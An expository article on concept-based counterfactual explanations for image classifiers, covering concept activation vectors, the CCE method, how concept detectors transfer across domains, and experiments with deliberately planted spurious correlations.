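# Transferring concept-based counterfactual explanation to new domains with pretrained concept detectors

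## Concept detectors, counterfactual explanations and what is transferred

A concept-based counterfactual explanation identifies a concept that would change a machine-learning model's output if someone added it to an input or removed it. A concept here is any property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as stripes, snow or an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph of a zebra "African hunting dog", one explanation could be that the label would have been "zebra" if the stripes had been stronger.

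*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) combines two existing ideas, concept activation vectors and counterfactual explanations. A conceptual counterfactual explanation, or CCE, is a small weighted set of concepts whose addition or removal corrects a model's mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a dermatologist trains a skin-disease classifier on her own hospital's patients and shares it with a colleague elsewhere. His patients differ in skin colour and age, and the model makes many mistakes on them. An explanation in terms of skin colour would help both doctors, but someone must first supply a way to recognise skin colour inside the model, and the labelled images needed for this may well come from neither hospital. The method therefore depends on transferring concepts from the data used to learn them (the source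 domain) to the data where the model is being explained (the target domain).

### Finding a concept inside a network

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list that a chosen layer produces for one input is that input's activation. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number, often hundreds or thousands in total. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed looking for meaningful directions in this space instead (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017).

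Their recipe leaves the network as it is. An analyst interested in stripes collects a positive set, say photographs of striped objects, and a negative set of random photographs. She runs both through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of points apart. Training produces a list of weights *v*, as long as the activation itself, and a single number *b*. For a new activation *z*, the detector computes

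*v* · *z* + *b*

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A positive value counts as "stripes present", a negative one as "stripes absent". The points where the value is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two groups, and *v* is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. This arrow is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

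A concept detector can be trained on few examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine when they tested which concepts matter for the class "dumbbell", and Abid and colleagues normally used 100 positive and 100 negative images. But with so few images in a space with so many directions, some boundary will nearly always separate the two groups. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted linear detectors for 148 object concepts, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and every detector classified its own training images perfectly. Success on the training images is therefore no evidence that a detector works, and it has to be tested on images it was not trained on.

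A detector gives a reading of whether stripes are present. Kim and colleagues wanted to know something further, namely whether the network's "zebra" output depends on them. Write *h*(*z*) for the score that the remaining layers assign to "zebra" when they receive the activation *z*. The sensitivity of "zebra" to stripes is the rate at which this score changes as *z* moves a tiny distance along *v*, with *v* scaled to length one:

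*S* = ∇*h*(*z*) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h*(*z*) lists how fast the score rises as each entry of the activation increases. Suppose a toy layer has only two entries, with *v* = (0.8, 0.6) and *b* = −1, and a photograph has the activation (3, 1). The detector's value is 2.4 + 0.6 − 1 = 2, so stripes are present. If the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), then *S* = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and a small step towards "more stripes" raises the zebra score. If the gradient is (2, −3), then *S* = 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, and the same step slightly lowers the score, even though the detector's value for the photograph is still 2.

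To extend the measure from one photograph to a whole class, Kim and colleagues calculate the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive, which they call the TCAV score, for "testing with concept activation vectors". If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive *S*, the score is 0.8, regardless of the size of the individual values. Since even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, they refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random negatives, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one widely used image network, this test ruled out a spurious result in which *dotted* had seemed to matter for zebras. Among the vectors that passed, *striped* consistently ranked highest.

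### Counterfactual explanations, and why pixels make poor ones

A counterfactual explanation describes a change large enough to alter the outcome, whereas the sensitivity score concerns an infinitely small change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. For example, an applicant was refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to understand how the model works internally. In general, the explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to a model's score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, which the paper describes using the philosophical term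 "closest possible world".

To compute one, they hold the model *f* fixed and search for an altered input *x*′ that makes the following sum small:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term pulls the output towards the desired value *y*′, and the second penalises distance from the original input *x*. The weight λ is raised step by step until the output is close enough to *y*′.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for one student kept the exam score the same, lowered the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 3.0 and changed race from 0 to 0.3, which is not a valid code. Restricting race to 0 or 1 fixes this. Wachter and colleagues also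 recommend a distance that adds up absolute changes, each divided by how much the variable normally varies, because it tends to leave most variables unchanged and so gives a short explanation.

Useful counterfactuals are much harder to find for images than for a form with three entries. The variables are pixels, and the smallest change that flips the label usually consists of tiny, barely visible adjustments to a great many of them. Computer-vision researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations and study them mostly as attacks. Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial perturbation is a counterfactual, and that the altered picture seems to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so it is close to the original but doesn't come from a possible world. Nobody can act on a list of ninety thousand pixels that should each be a shade darker, whereas a loan applicant can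 act on "£15,000 more".

People struggle to read pixel-level explanations even when the image is unaltered. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. The researchers then showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel affects the output. Participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of the caption-free test. But participants saw only the maps, so the experiment is better evidence against pixel maps than for the readability of concept scores.

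### Measuring a concept and changing it

Using concepts in place of pixels requires two operations, measurement and intervention. Measurement reads how much of a concept an activation contains. Intervention alters the activation so that it contains more or less of the concept, then runs the rest of the network to see the output. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, describe concept-based explanation in general as two such steps, first finding how the model encodes a concept and then determining its effect on the output. They intervene by erasing a concept from the activation, and if the prediction changes, the concept was necessary for the original prediction.

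A counterfactual requires both intervening on a concept and measuring it. We intervene to find out what the model would have predicted if the concept had been different. But we can't tell whether the proposed change makes sense without measuring the concept first, since adding stripes to a picture already full of them explains very little.

A CAV appears to provide both a way to read a concept and a way to add it. One reads the concept by computing *v* · *z* + *b*, and adds it by replacing *z* with *z* plus some multiple of *v*. Adding it this way assumes that the later layers will respond to the change as they would to more stripes. The fitting procedure did not test this, because it chose *v* only to separate striped from unstriped examples. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of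 causal claims, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. In the zebra example, an accurate detector would be evidence of association, since it shows that stripes go along with a pattern in the activations. Adding *v* to many activations and recording the outputs would be an intervention, which shows what that edit does on average. The claim that *this* photograph, with more stripes, would have received the right label is a counterfactual.

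Counterfactual questions, the top rung, are in one respect easier to answer for a frozen network, whose weights no longer change, than in medicine or economics. One can rerun the upper layers on the same activation with the edit in place and read off the output. However, this does not show whether the edited activation resembles the one that a more heavily striped photograph would have produced. This is a practical concern, because Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions in language models that detect a concept well but suppress it when added.

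### What crosses from one domain to another

"Transferring a concept" can mean several different procedures, and it matters which one is in play because they break in different places.

An analyst can reuse labelled examples of a concept in a new network, but she has to fit a new CAV there. A CAV has meaning only inside the network where it was fitted, because entries in the same position of two networks' activations are unrelated. She can run a public collection such as Broden, whose images are labelled for objects, textures and scenes, through the model she wants to explain and fit new detectors to its activations. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for skin lesions. They took labelled examples of eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as the blue-whitish veil, from the Derm7pt dataset and fitted detectors inside a network trained on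 a different dataset, HAM10000, so nobody had to label the HAM10000 images for concepts.

A researcher can also reuse the fitted detector itself, keeping *v* and *b* and applying them to new inputs of the same frozen network. This takes almost no extra work. Abid and colleagues fit their detectors once per model and then use them on any number of misclassified images. Training the network further makes the detector unreliable, because the activations change while *v* stays fixed. Researchers often refit a detector on borrowed examples and then apply it to data from another source. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for example, also used the same skin concepts on images from a third collection, SIIM-ISIC, so their concepts, network and test images all came from different sources.

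The analyst can also define the concept in words, without labelled images. A vision-language model such as CLIP places images and text in a shared space, where a picture of a striped shirt lies near the phrase "a striped shirt". Yuksekgonul and colleagues feed the word "stripes" to CLIP's text encoder and use the resulting vector as the concept vector. Using this method with a model other than CLIP requires a map between the two models' activation spaces. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that a single linear layer works surprisingly well for this, even between very different models. Canizales and colleagues fit such maps in both directions by least squares, using ordinary training images without concept labels. This approach transfers CLIP's learned association between words and appearances, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider good for everyday concepts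 such as *red* or *thorns* but less reliable for concepts such as the blue-whitish veil. Some methods instead use a vision-language model to label images from the target domain, and the analyst then fits detectors to those images in the usual way. These detectors are trained on images from the target domain, but they inherit the labelling model's mistakes.

### Three ways in which domains differ

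People most want an explanation when a model fails, and models often fail because their inputs have changed. The concept detectors use the same network's activations on those inputs, so whatever caused the mistake may also have made the detectors less accurate, to a degree that depends on the kind of change.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *P*(*x*) changes, but *P*(*c*|*x*), the probability that concept *c* is present given input *x*, stays the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a model that learns from photographs of dogs and is then shown drawings of dogs. A detector trained only on photographs can misclassify the drawings, even if everyone agrees on what a dog is. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) treat covariate shift as the main danger in borrowing a concept dataset in *On the Faithfulness of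 Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, a study of models that score named concepts first and predict from those scores.

A change of correlation is harder to notice. Abid and colleagues trained classifiers on animal pictures in which, for instance, every dog appeared with snow. A detector for the concept *dog* fitted on those pictures would be at least partly a snow detector. It might pass every test on similar pictures but miss a dog on a carpet and detect one on an empty ski slope. Snow here is a spurious correlate, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define as a feature that predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it.

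Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives a minimal model of the problem. Each input has a core feature, which always determines the right answer, and a spurious feature, which matches the right answer with a probability that varies between environments. A detector that relies wholly on the spurious feature is 95% accurate where that probability is 0.95 and 50% accurate where it is 0.5. If the correlation is equally strong in all the source data, it is impossible to tell from that data that the correlation is unstable. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a simple example, a training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A model cannot learn from this set whether "square" refers to the shape or the colour.

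The snow case also meets the definition of covariate shift, since a dog on a carpet is still a dog and only the mix of pictures has changed. It deserves its own name because the remedy differs. A wider range of drawing styles doesn't help a detector that has learned to recognize dogs by snow. It needs pictures of each without the other.

Finally, the concept itself can change meaning. Suppose an analyst fits a detector for *football* on pictures with British labels, where the ball is round, and then uses it on pictures with American labels, where the ball is pointed at both ends. The same photograph now has a different correct label, so *P*(*c*|*x*) has changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a survey, ranks this as the hardest kind of shift, one under which neither standard transfer learning nor the usual methods of domain adaptation can guarantee that a model will generalise.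 Collecting more pictures from the target domain does not help until somebody labels them according to the new meaning. Defining the concept in words does not solve the problem either, because CLIP's vector for "football" reflects whatever mixture of British and American usage its training captions contained.

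## Explaining a classifier's mistakes with a bank of concepts

In the slides for their talk at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, Abid and colleagues show a classifier that misclassified a zebra as an African crocodile with 78% confidence. CCE explains the mistake with two concept scores, 0.43 for *field* and −0.79 for *water*. Adding some of the *field* concept to the image's activation and removing a good deal of the *water* concept would move the classifier towards "zebra". A developer might respond by collecting photographs of zebras in more varied surroundings.

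To get these numbers, an analyst needs the misclassified picture, its correct label, access to the classifier's inner layers and a bank of concept detectors. She can do this without the classifier's training data and without retraining anything, so CCE is practical for someone who has only downloaded a model.

### Fault-lines, the predecessor

Concept-based counterfactuals are slightly older than CCE. In *CoCoX*, Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020) explain a classifier's choice with "fault-lines", a term from cognitive psychology for the features that people change when they imagine an alternative. A fault-line is the smallest set of concepts that one must add to or delete from an image to change the classifier's prediction to another given class. For example, adding wool and removing the beard and horns changes the prediction from "goat" to "sheep".

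The procedure in *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) begins with the classifier's own training images. It picks out the regions of each image that most influence the class scores, then groups similar regions across images into clusters, each of which becomes a concept. It then uses Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure to select the concepts that matter for the predicted class and for the alternative class. Finally, an optimiser chooses which concepts of the predicted class to remove and which concepts of the alternative to add, with a penalty on the number of changes. It can only add or remove a concept such as wool entirely, not adjust how much of it is present.

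The 2021 paper also tested whether fault-lines help people predict the classifier's output. Participants studied 25 images and then tried to predict the output on 8 new ones. Non-experts who had seen fault-lines as explanations scored 69%, against 50% for those who had seen concept sensitivity scores and 21% for those who had seen no explanation. The groups had only about 12 people each, and the researchers had removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand.

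CoCoX takes its concepts from the same images used to train the classifier, so it involves no transfer and can't be used without those images. CCE removes this requirement by taking its concepts from elsewhere.

### Building the bank

For everyday photographs, Abid and colleagues drew up a list of 170 concepts, including objects such as *mirror*, settings such as *snow*, textures such as *stripes*, and image qualities such as *blurriness* and *greenness*. They adapted many of the concepts from Broden, the public collection of labelled images that *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced. Broden merges five older datasets and gives every concept a single English name. In most of its images, the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a black patch on a cat's front leg counts as *cat*, *leg* and *black*.

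Abid and colleagues ran each concept's positive and negative images through ResNet18, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They recorded the activations at the penultimate layer, just before the class scores, and fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the two groups by the widest possible gap.

They then tested each detector on held-out images and discarded it if its accuracy was below 0.7. Only *mouse* (0.68) and *awning* (0.66) failed, which left 168 concepts. Accuracy varied considerably among the remaining detectors, with *water* at 0.98, *snow* at 0.84 and *bed* at 0.77. Abid and colleagues chose the threshold because it worked well in practice. It is lenient, since guessing would score about 0.5, and even high accuracy does not show that a detector has learned the intended concept.

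### Choosing the weights

Let *m* = *v* · *z* + *b* be a detector's value for the misclassified picture, with *v* scaled to length one and *b* scaled by the same factor. Then *m* is the signed distance from the picture's activation *z* to the detector's boundary. Abid and colleagues call this distance the margin.

Margins are not comparable between concepts, because *redness* may span a longer distance in activation space than *polka dots*. CCE therefore measures each concept in its own unit, the vector *d* × *v*, where *d* is the largest margin among the images that the analyst used to fit the detector. A weight of 1 for *redness* adds as much redness as the reddest of those images contained.

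CCE gives every concept in the bank a weight *w*ᵢ, and looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

cross-entropy + 0.1 × Σ|*w*ᵢ| + 0.01 × √(Σ*w*ᵢ²)

The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label after the weighted concepts are added to the activation. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The penalty on the absolute weights keeps the explanation short, because a concept gets a nonzero weight only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.1 per unit of weight. The other, much weaker penalty makes the optimiser less likely to put one very large weight on a single concept when several similar concepts would do.

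Without further limits, the optimiser could add stripes to a picture that is already full of them, or pile on a hundred times as much snow as any photograph contains. CCE prevents this by restricting each weight to a range that depends on *m*. If the detector's value indicates that the concept is absent, the weight may not be negative and can rise at most to

(*d* − *m*) / *d*

Weights are measured in units of *d*, the largest margin seen so far, so adding a weight *w* raises the margin from *m* to *m* + *wd*. The result should not exceed *d*. If the concept is present, the weight may not be positive, and it can fall only until the margin reaches *d*min, the smallest value seen among the fitting images. The lower limit is therefore (*d*min − *m*) / *d*. The published formula divides by *d*min instead, which is evidently a slip, because *d*min is negative and the limit would be positive.

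The optimiser uses projected gradient descent. It repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the sum fastest, then resets any weight outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. It stops when the weights settle, which takes less than 0.3 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor.

The final weights may not correct the label, since the limits can stop the optimiser too early. The limits also treat each concept separately, although the vectors of related concepts can point partly the same way. Adding *mountain* may therefore also raise the reading for *snow*, and several weights that are each within range can together push a reading past its supposed maximum.

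### A worked example, before and after a shift

Suppose a network's penultimate layer has only two entries, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the bank contains one concept, *snow*, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = −1.2 and *d* = 2. A classifier has learned to associate dogs with snow. Its score for "dog" is 2*z*₂ − 1.5, which the logistic function 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)) turns into a probability. A photograph of a dog on a carpet has the activation (0.5, 0.5).

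The score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.38, so the classifier misclassifies the picture. The margin for *snow* is 0.3 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.5. Snow is absent, as it should be, and its weight may rise to (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

One unit of snow is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). A weight of 1 moves the activation to (1.7, 2.1), which raises the score to 2.7 and the probability to 0.94. The cross-entropy drops from 0.97 to 0.07, while the penalties add 0.11. The optimiser would increase the weight to about 1.2, where the sum of cross-entropy and penalties is lowest and the probability is 0.97. The explanation, that the classifier would have recognised the dog if there had been snow, correctly describes the classifier's flaw.

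Now suppose the pictures come from a different source, perhaps another camera, and this adds 1.5 to the first entry of every activation. The same dog on the same carpet now has the activation (2, 0.5). The classifier's score doesn't depend on the first entry, so the probability of "dog" is still 0.38 and the classifier makes the same mistake for the same reason. But the margin for *snow* is now 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.2 = +0.4, so the detector wrongly detects snow on the carpet.

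The upper limit for the weight is therefore 0. Each gradient step still pushes the weight upwards, and the projection then returns it to 0. CCE can no longer propose snow, even though adding a unit of snow would still raise the probability to 0.94.

If a new domain shifts all activations by a vector *s*, the detector's margin changes by *v* · *s*, and the classifier's score changes according to its own weights. In the example, the margin changes by 0.9 and the score by 0. A shift at right angles to *v* would not change the snow detector's margin, even if it changed the classifier's score. A shift opposite to the one in the example could hide snow that is present, and CCE might then suggest adding snow to a snowy picture.

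The analyst can loosen the rule by requiring a larger margin before a concept counts as present. Abid and colleagues set this threshold to 0 by default but mention higher values as an option. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin of 0.4 would no longer block *snow*. Its weight could rise to (2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.8, increasing the probability to 0.89. But CCE could then also add snow to pictures that already contain a little.

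### Twenty models with a planted flaw

Nobody knows the true cause of most real mistakes, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Abid and colleagues therefore trained classifiers with flaws they had chosen. Their photographs of animals, sorted by surroundings, came from *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022).

Liang and Zou built the collection from Visual Genome, a set of more than 100,000 photographs with lists of the objects in each. For the class "cat", they gathered all the cat pictures, formed one group per listed object, such as *cat with sink* or *cat with fence*, and dropped groups of fewer than 25 pictures. The result is 12,868 groups in 410 classes. Because each group is defined by an object, we know how the contexts of any two groups differ. Such differences can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. When Liang and Zou trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs and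 tested it on pictures of dogs with shelves, its accuracy fell from 84% to 24% as they chose training pictures of dogs from contexts less and less similar to those in the test.

Abid and colleagues created 20 training sets of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each set, one animal appears only with a particular concept, such as dogs with *snow* or cats with a *keyboard*. The affected animal is a cat or dog in 16 of the 20 sets. They trained one model on each set, using 750 images, and checked whether it had learned to rely on the concept. On average, the models recognised the affected animal in 82% of pictures with the concept and 50% of pictures without it. For dogs and snow, the figures were 76% and 12%. For elephants and buildings, they were 82% and 72%. With 50 pictures of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that this model relied much on buildings.

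The test used 50 misclassified pictures per model, all without the companion. CCE succeeded on a picture if the planted concept was among its top three concepts.

Abid and colleagues compared this with a simpler version of CCE that adds a full unit of one concept at a time and ranks concepts by how much the probability of the correct label rises. They also compared it with Kim and colleagues' sensitivity *S* for the single picture, with CoCoX, and with three concepts drawn at random. As a control, they applied CCE to a model trained on pictures of the animals in mixed surroundings. In the table below, the rank is the planted concept's median position within a scenario, averaged over the 20 scenarios.

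| Method | Planted concept in top three | Rank of planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE, all concepts together | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, re-implemented | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE on the control model | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Sensitivity *S* | 0.003 | 76.5 |

*S* and the one-concept version of CCE contrast strikingly, even though both consider concepts one at a time. *S* measures the effect of an infinitely small step, while CCE takes a step as long as the concept's largest observed margin. Abid and colleagues add that *S* was not meant to explain single pictures.

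The CoCoX result of 0.73 may understate what the original method could do. The public code did not contain the algorithm and the paper did not give its settings, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version. It allowed fractional changes, used a different optimiser, and left out the step that selects concepts for each class.

Optimising all the concepts together did only slightly better on average than the one-concept version, and it did not do better in every case. When dogs had appeared only with chairs, the full method found *chair* for 98% of the mistakes, compared with 36% for the one-concept version. With dogs and sand, the one-concept version did better, at 90% compared with 76%.

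The stronger argument for the full method is that it accounts for what is already in the picture. Abid and colleagues trained another model on 50 pictures of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with a bed. The one-concept version attributed every mistake they show to missing water and a missing bed, even when the dog was already next to water. With the limits in place, the score for *water* dropped on that picture. They show this on a few examples and don't report how often it happens.

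On the control model, the planted concept rarely came up in 17 of the 20 scenarios. In the other three, CCE put *water* in the top three for 66% of the bird pictures, *horse* for 50% of the dog pictures, and *cabinet* for 18% of the cat pictures. These three alone bring the average across all scenarios to at least 0.067, above the 0.04 given in the paper's summary. Birds and water presumably often appear together in ordinary photographs, so even a model with no planted flaw may link them. A high score for *water* is therefore weak evidence that someone deliberately skewed the training set, although it may still describe what the model relies on.

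The success rate is lower with only the top one or two concepts than with the top three, because CCE sometimes ranks *dog* or *muzzle* above *snow*. A developer learns little from those two concepts, since one would expect a picture with more dog in it to look more like a dog to the classifier.

The experiment gives some indirect evidence about how well the detectors transfer. CCE cannot give a positive weight to a concept whose detector already registers it as present. In seven scenarios, including dogs with snow and dogs with a bed, CCE found the planted concept for every picture. The detectors must therefore have correctly registered it as absent in practically all of those pictures, even though the pictures came from a different collection than the detectors' training images and the *bed* detector was right only 77% of the time on its own held-out images. But none of the test pictures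 contained the planted concept, so the experiment does not measure how often the detectors recognise a concept that is present.

In real training sets, the dogs are rarely all in the snow, so Abid and colleagues repeated the test with the planted concept in only some of the training pictures. When it appeared in about 20% or more of them, CCE still identified it in a majority of the scenarios. They also tried a batch version, which finds one set of weights for many mistakes by averaging both the cross-entropy and the limits. If *snow* could rise to 1.25 in one picture and is already present in another, the shared limit is 0.625. This version also ranked the planted concept among the main causes.

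In a smaller experiment, Abid and colleagues changed the pictures rather than the model. They took photographs of Granny Smith apples that SqueezeNet, another ImageNet classifier, recognised correctly, and gradually removed their colour. As the probability of "Granny Smith" fell, the weight for *greenness* rose. The trend was clear when averaged over 25 apples, though a few pictures did not follow it. The weight for *redness* showed the same pattern for a robin and a strawberry.

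### What the unchanged layers contributed

According to the paper's appendix, Abid and colleagues retrained only the classification layer in the 20 models and left the layers below it as they were after ImageNet training. A given photograph therefore produced the same penultimate activation in all 20 models and in the control, so one bank of detectors could be used for all of them. Training on pictures of dogs in the snow would not have changed how the network represents snow, because it did not update the layers that represent it.

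This setup favours transfer considerably. The detectors moved from Broden's photographs to Visual Genome's, and both sets consist largely of everyday scenes. Only the network's last layer changed, and the detectors don't use it.

Because the classification layer is linear, adding a unit of snow raises the score for "dog" by the same amount in every picture. Pictures differ in their starting scores, in which other animals compete for the label, and in the limits on each weight, but a concept that ranks high for one mistake still tends to rank high for others in the same scenario. The 50 pictures per scenario are therefore not independent evidence, and the experiment is closer to 20 tests than to 1,000.

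Retraining the whole network can change a concept's direction substantially. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) compared the image network DINOv3 before and after further training to tell individual gorillas apart. They fitted linear detectors for the animals' sex and age at every layer. The concepts were about as easy to detect after the training as before, even for gorillas the network had never seen. But the old and new directions for sex grew further apart from layer to layer, and in the final layer their cosine similarity was only about 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 75 degrees.

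An analyst who kept using her old detectors after the gorilla training would have added mostly the wrong thing. CCE avoids this by calling for a new concept bank for each model, but the 20-model experiment did not test that step.

### When the right concept is missing

The bank contained the planted concept in all 20 scenarios. It isn't guaranteed to contain the concept behind a real mistake, so Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from the bank, reran CCE on 50 mistakes per scenario, and listed the five concepts with the best average rank.

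| Planted flaw (concept removed) | Top five concepts without it |
|---|---|
| Dogs with a bed | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dogs with snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Dogs with cars | bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
| Cats with grass | tree, mouth, field, path, blind |
| Bears with chairs | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Elephants with buildings | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

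Abid and colleagues conclude that the concepts hint at the missing one in almost all scenarios. This is true for *bed*, since anyone who sees *sofa*, *bedclothes* and *headboard* will think of bedrooms. It is less clear for *snow*. A developer who doesn't know the answer would see *mountain*, but also *car*, *minibike* and *headlight*, and might well conclude that the model relies on traffic. *Headlight* is also on the list for cars, and the list for buildings begins with two farm animals. These concepts are hints only for someone who already knows what to look for, and Abid and colleagues did not ask anyone to guess the missing concept.

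The same thing can happen with a complete bank. In the worked example, the domain shift left *snow* in the bank but set its upper limit to 0, which had the same effect for that picture as leaving it out. CCE would then return whichever of the 167 other concepts raised the score for "dog", perhaps *mountain* and *car*, and the developer would have no sign that the *snow* detector had failed.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much people can do with concept scores when they don't know the flaw in advance, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They too trained models with planted flaws, for example by adding a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the planted signal to other pictures changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.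 Kim and colleagues' concept scores revealed visible signals, such as a tag or a stripe pattern, when the tester knew to include them as concepts. A blurred background was harder to detect.

They then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, and warned half of them about possible spurious signals. None of the explanation methods helped the unwarned participants notice the flaw. Concept scores were the only method that helped the warned participants, and only when the signal was visible.

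CCE requires somewhat less of its user than this, because it searches the whole bank, so the user doesn't have to suspect snow in particular. But someone must still have thought to include *snow* among the 170 concepts. That is easy enough for photographs of pets, but concepts such as sofas and headlights are of little use for medical images, so Abid and colleagues added clinical concepts for their skin and chest X-ray experiments. They advise consulting experts in the field when building a bank.

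The missing-concept test also suggests that a mistake can have several conceptual repairs, of which CCE returns one. Canizales and colleagues list them all by testing sets of concepts, starting with single ones. They keep every set whose erasure changes the prediction, provided that no concept can be left out of it. Testing every combination would take far too long, because the number of combinations doubles with each concept added to the bank. They therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, which lets them check a set with a single run of the upper layers. Counting how often each set occurs over many pictures then shows which explanations are typical of a given kind of mistake. A developer would see the competing explanations side by side, but still only in terms of the concepts in the bank.

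Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, do without the list. They need a frozen classifier and a set of held-out images with ordinary class labels. For each class, they cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to it and break the patches' activations down into about ten recurring components, which serve as the concept bank. Then, much as in CCE, they nudge the activation of each misclassified image towards the correct answer. A component is suspicious if the nudge tends to switch it on in images the classifier wrongly left out of the class and off in images the classifier wrongly included.

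On Waterbirds, a standard test set in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, the suspicious components corresponded to the backgrounds. Suppressing these components raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures by up to 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Because the bank comes from the classifier's own activations on the audited images, the method doesn't need to transfer detectors between datasets.

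The components have no names, however, so somebody has to look at the patches and decide what they have in common. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with a known flaw that links blond hair to gender, the suspicious components matched the gender labels only weakly, so "gender" would have been a poor name for them. Suppressing them still improved accuracy on the worst-affected group by up to 10.4 points, so the classifier was evidently relying on them.

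## Accurate detectors that have not learned their concept

CCE tests its detectors on held-out images from the same concept dataset as their training images. A "horse" detector that had actually learned to detect pasture could therefore pass this test, and CCE would then add pasture to a picture and label the change "horse".

### One classifier, two concept datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the same classifier twice, first with concept labels from ADE20k (19,733 images) and then with labels from Pascal (10,103 images). The classifier is a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Both datasets are part of Broden, the source of many of CCE's concepts.

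Their simplest method is a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts in each image, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts used small. The concepts with the largest weights serve as the explanation.

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
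| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so the regression was far more likely to use them in Pascal. Their presence in the Pascal column is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises corn fields partly by dogs. The two datasets also show the same places differently. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room. A regression is also limited to the concepts its images contain. *Plaything* and *road* were presumably the best available substitutes for an ice rink, much as *car* and *minibike* replaced snow when Abid and colleagues removed *snow* from their concept bank.

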